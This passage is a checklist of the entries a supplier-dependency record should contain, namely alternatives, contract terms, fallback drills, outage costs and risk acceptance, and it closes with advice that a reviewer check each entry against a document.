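- **Alternatives.** The other suppliers and milder measures that the buyer considered, with the reason for rejecting each.
- **Contract.** The terms the buyer obtained, and those it asked for and did not get.
- **Fallback.** The date of the last drill, the time it took to switch, the tasks that failed, and any company or government that could stop both systems.
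- **Cost.** The outage calculation with a source for every number, or the longest tolerable outage where an average would mislead.
- **Acceptance.** The risks that remain, the official who accepted them, and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a new owner, a new model version or a change in the law.

The reviewer should be able to check each entry against a document. If the record lists a fallback but gives no drill date or measured switching time, the reviewer should assume nobody has tried it.
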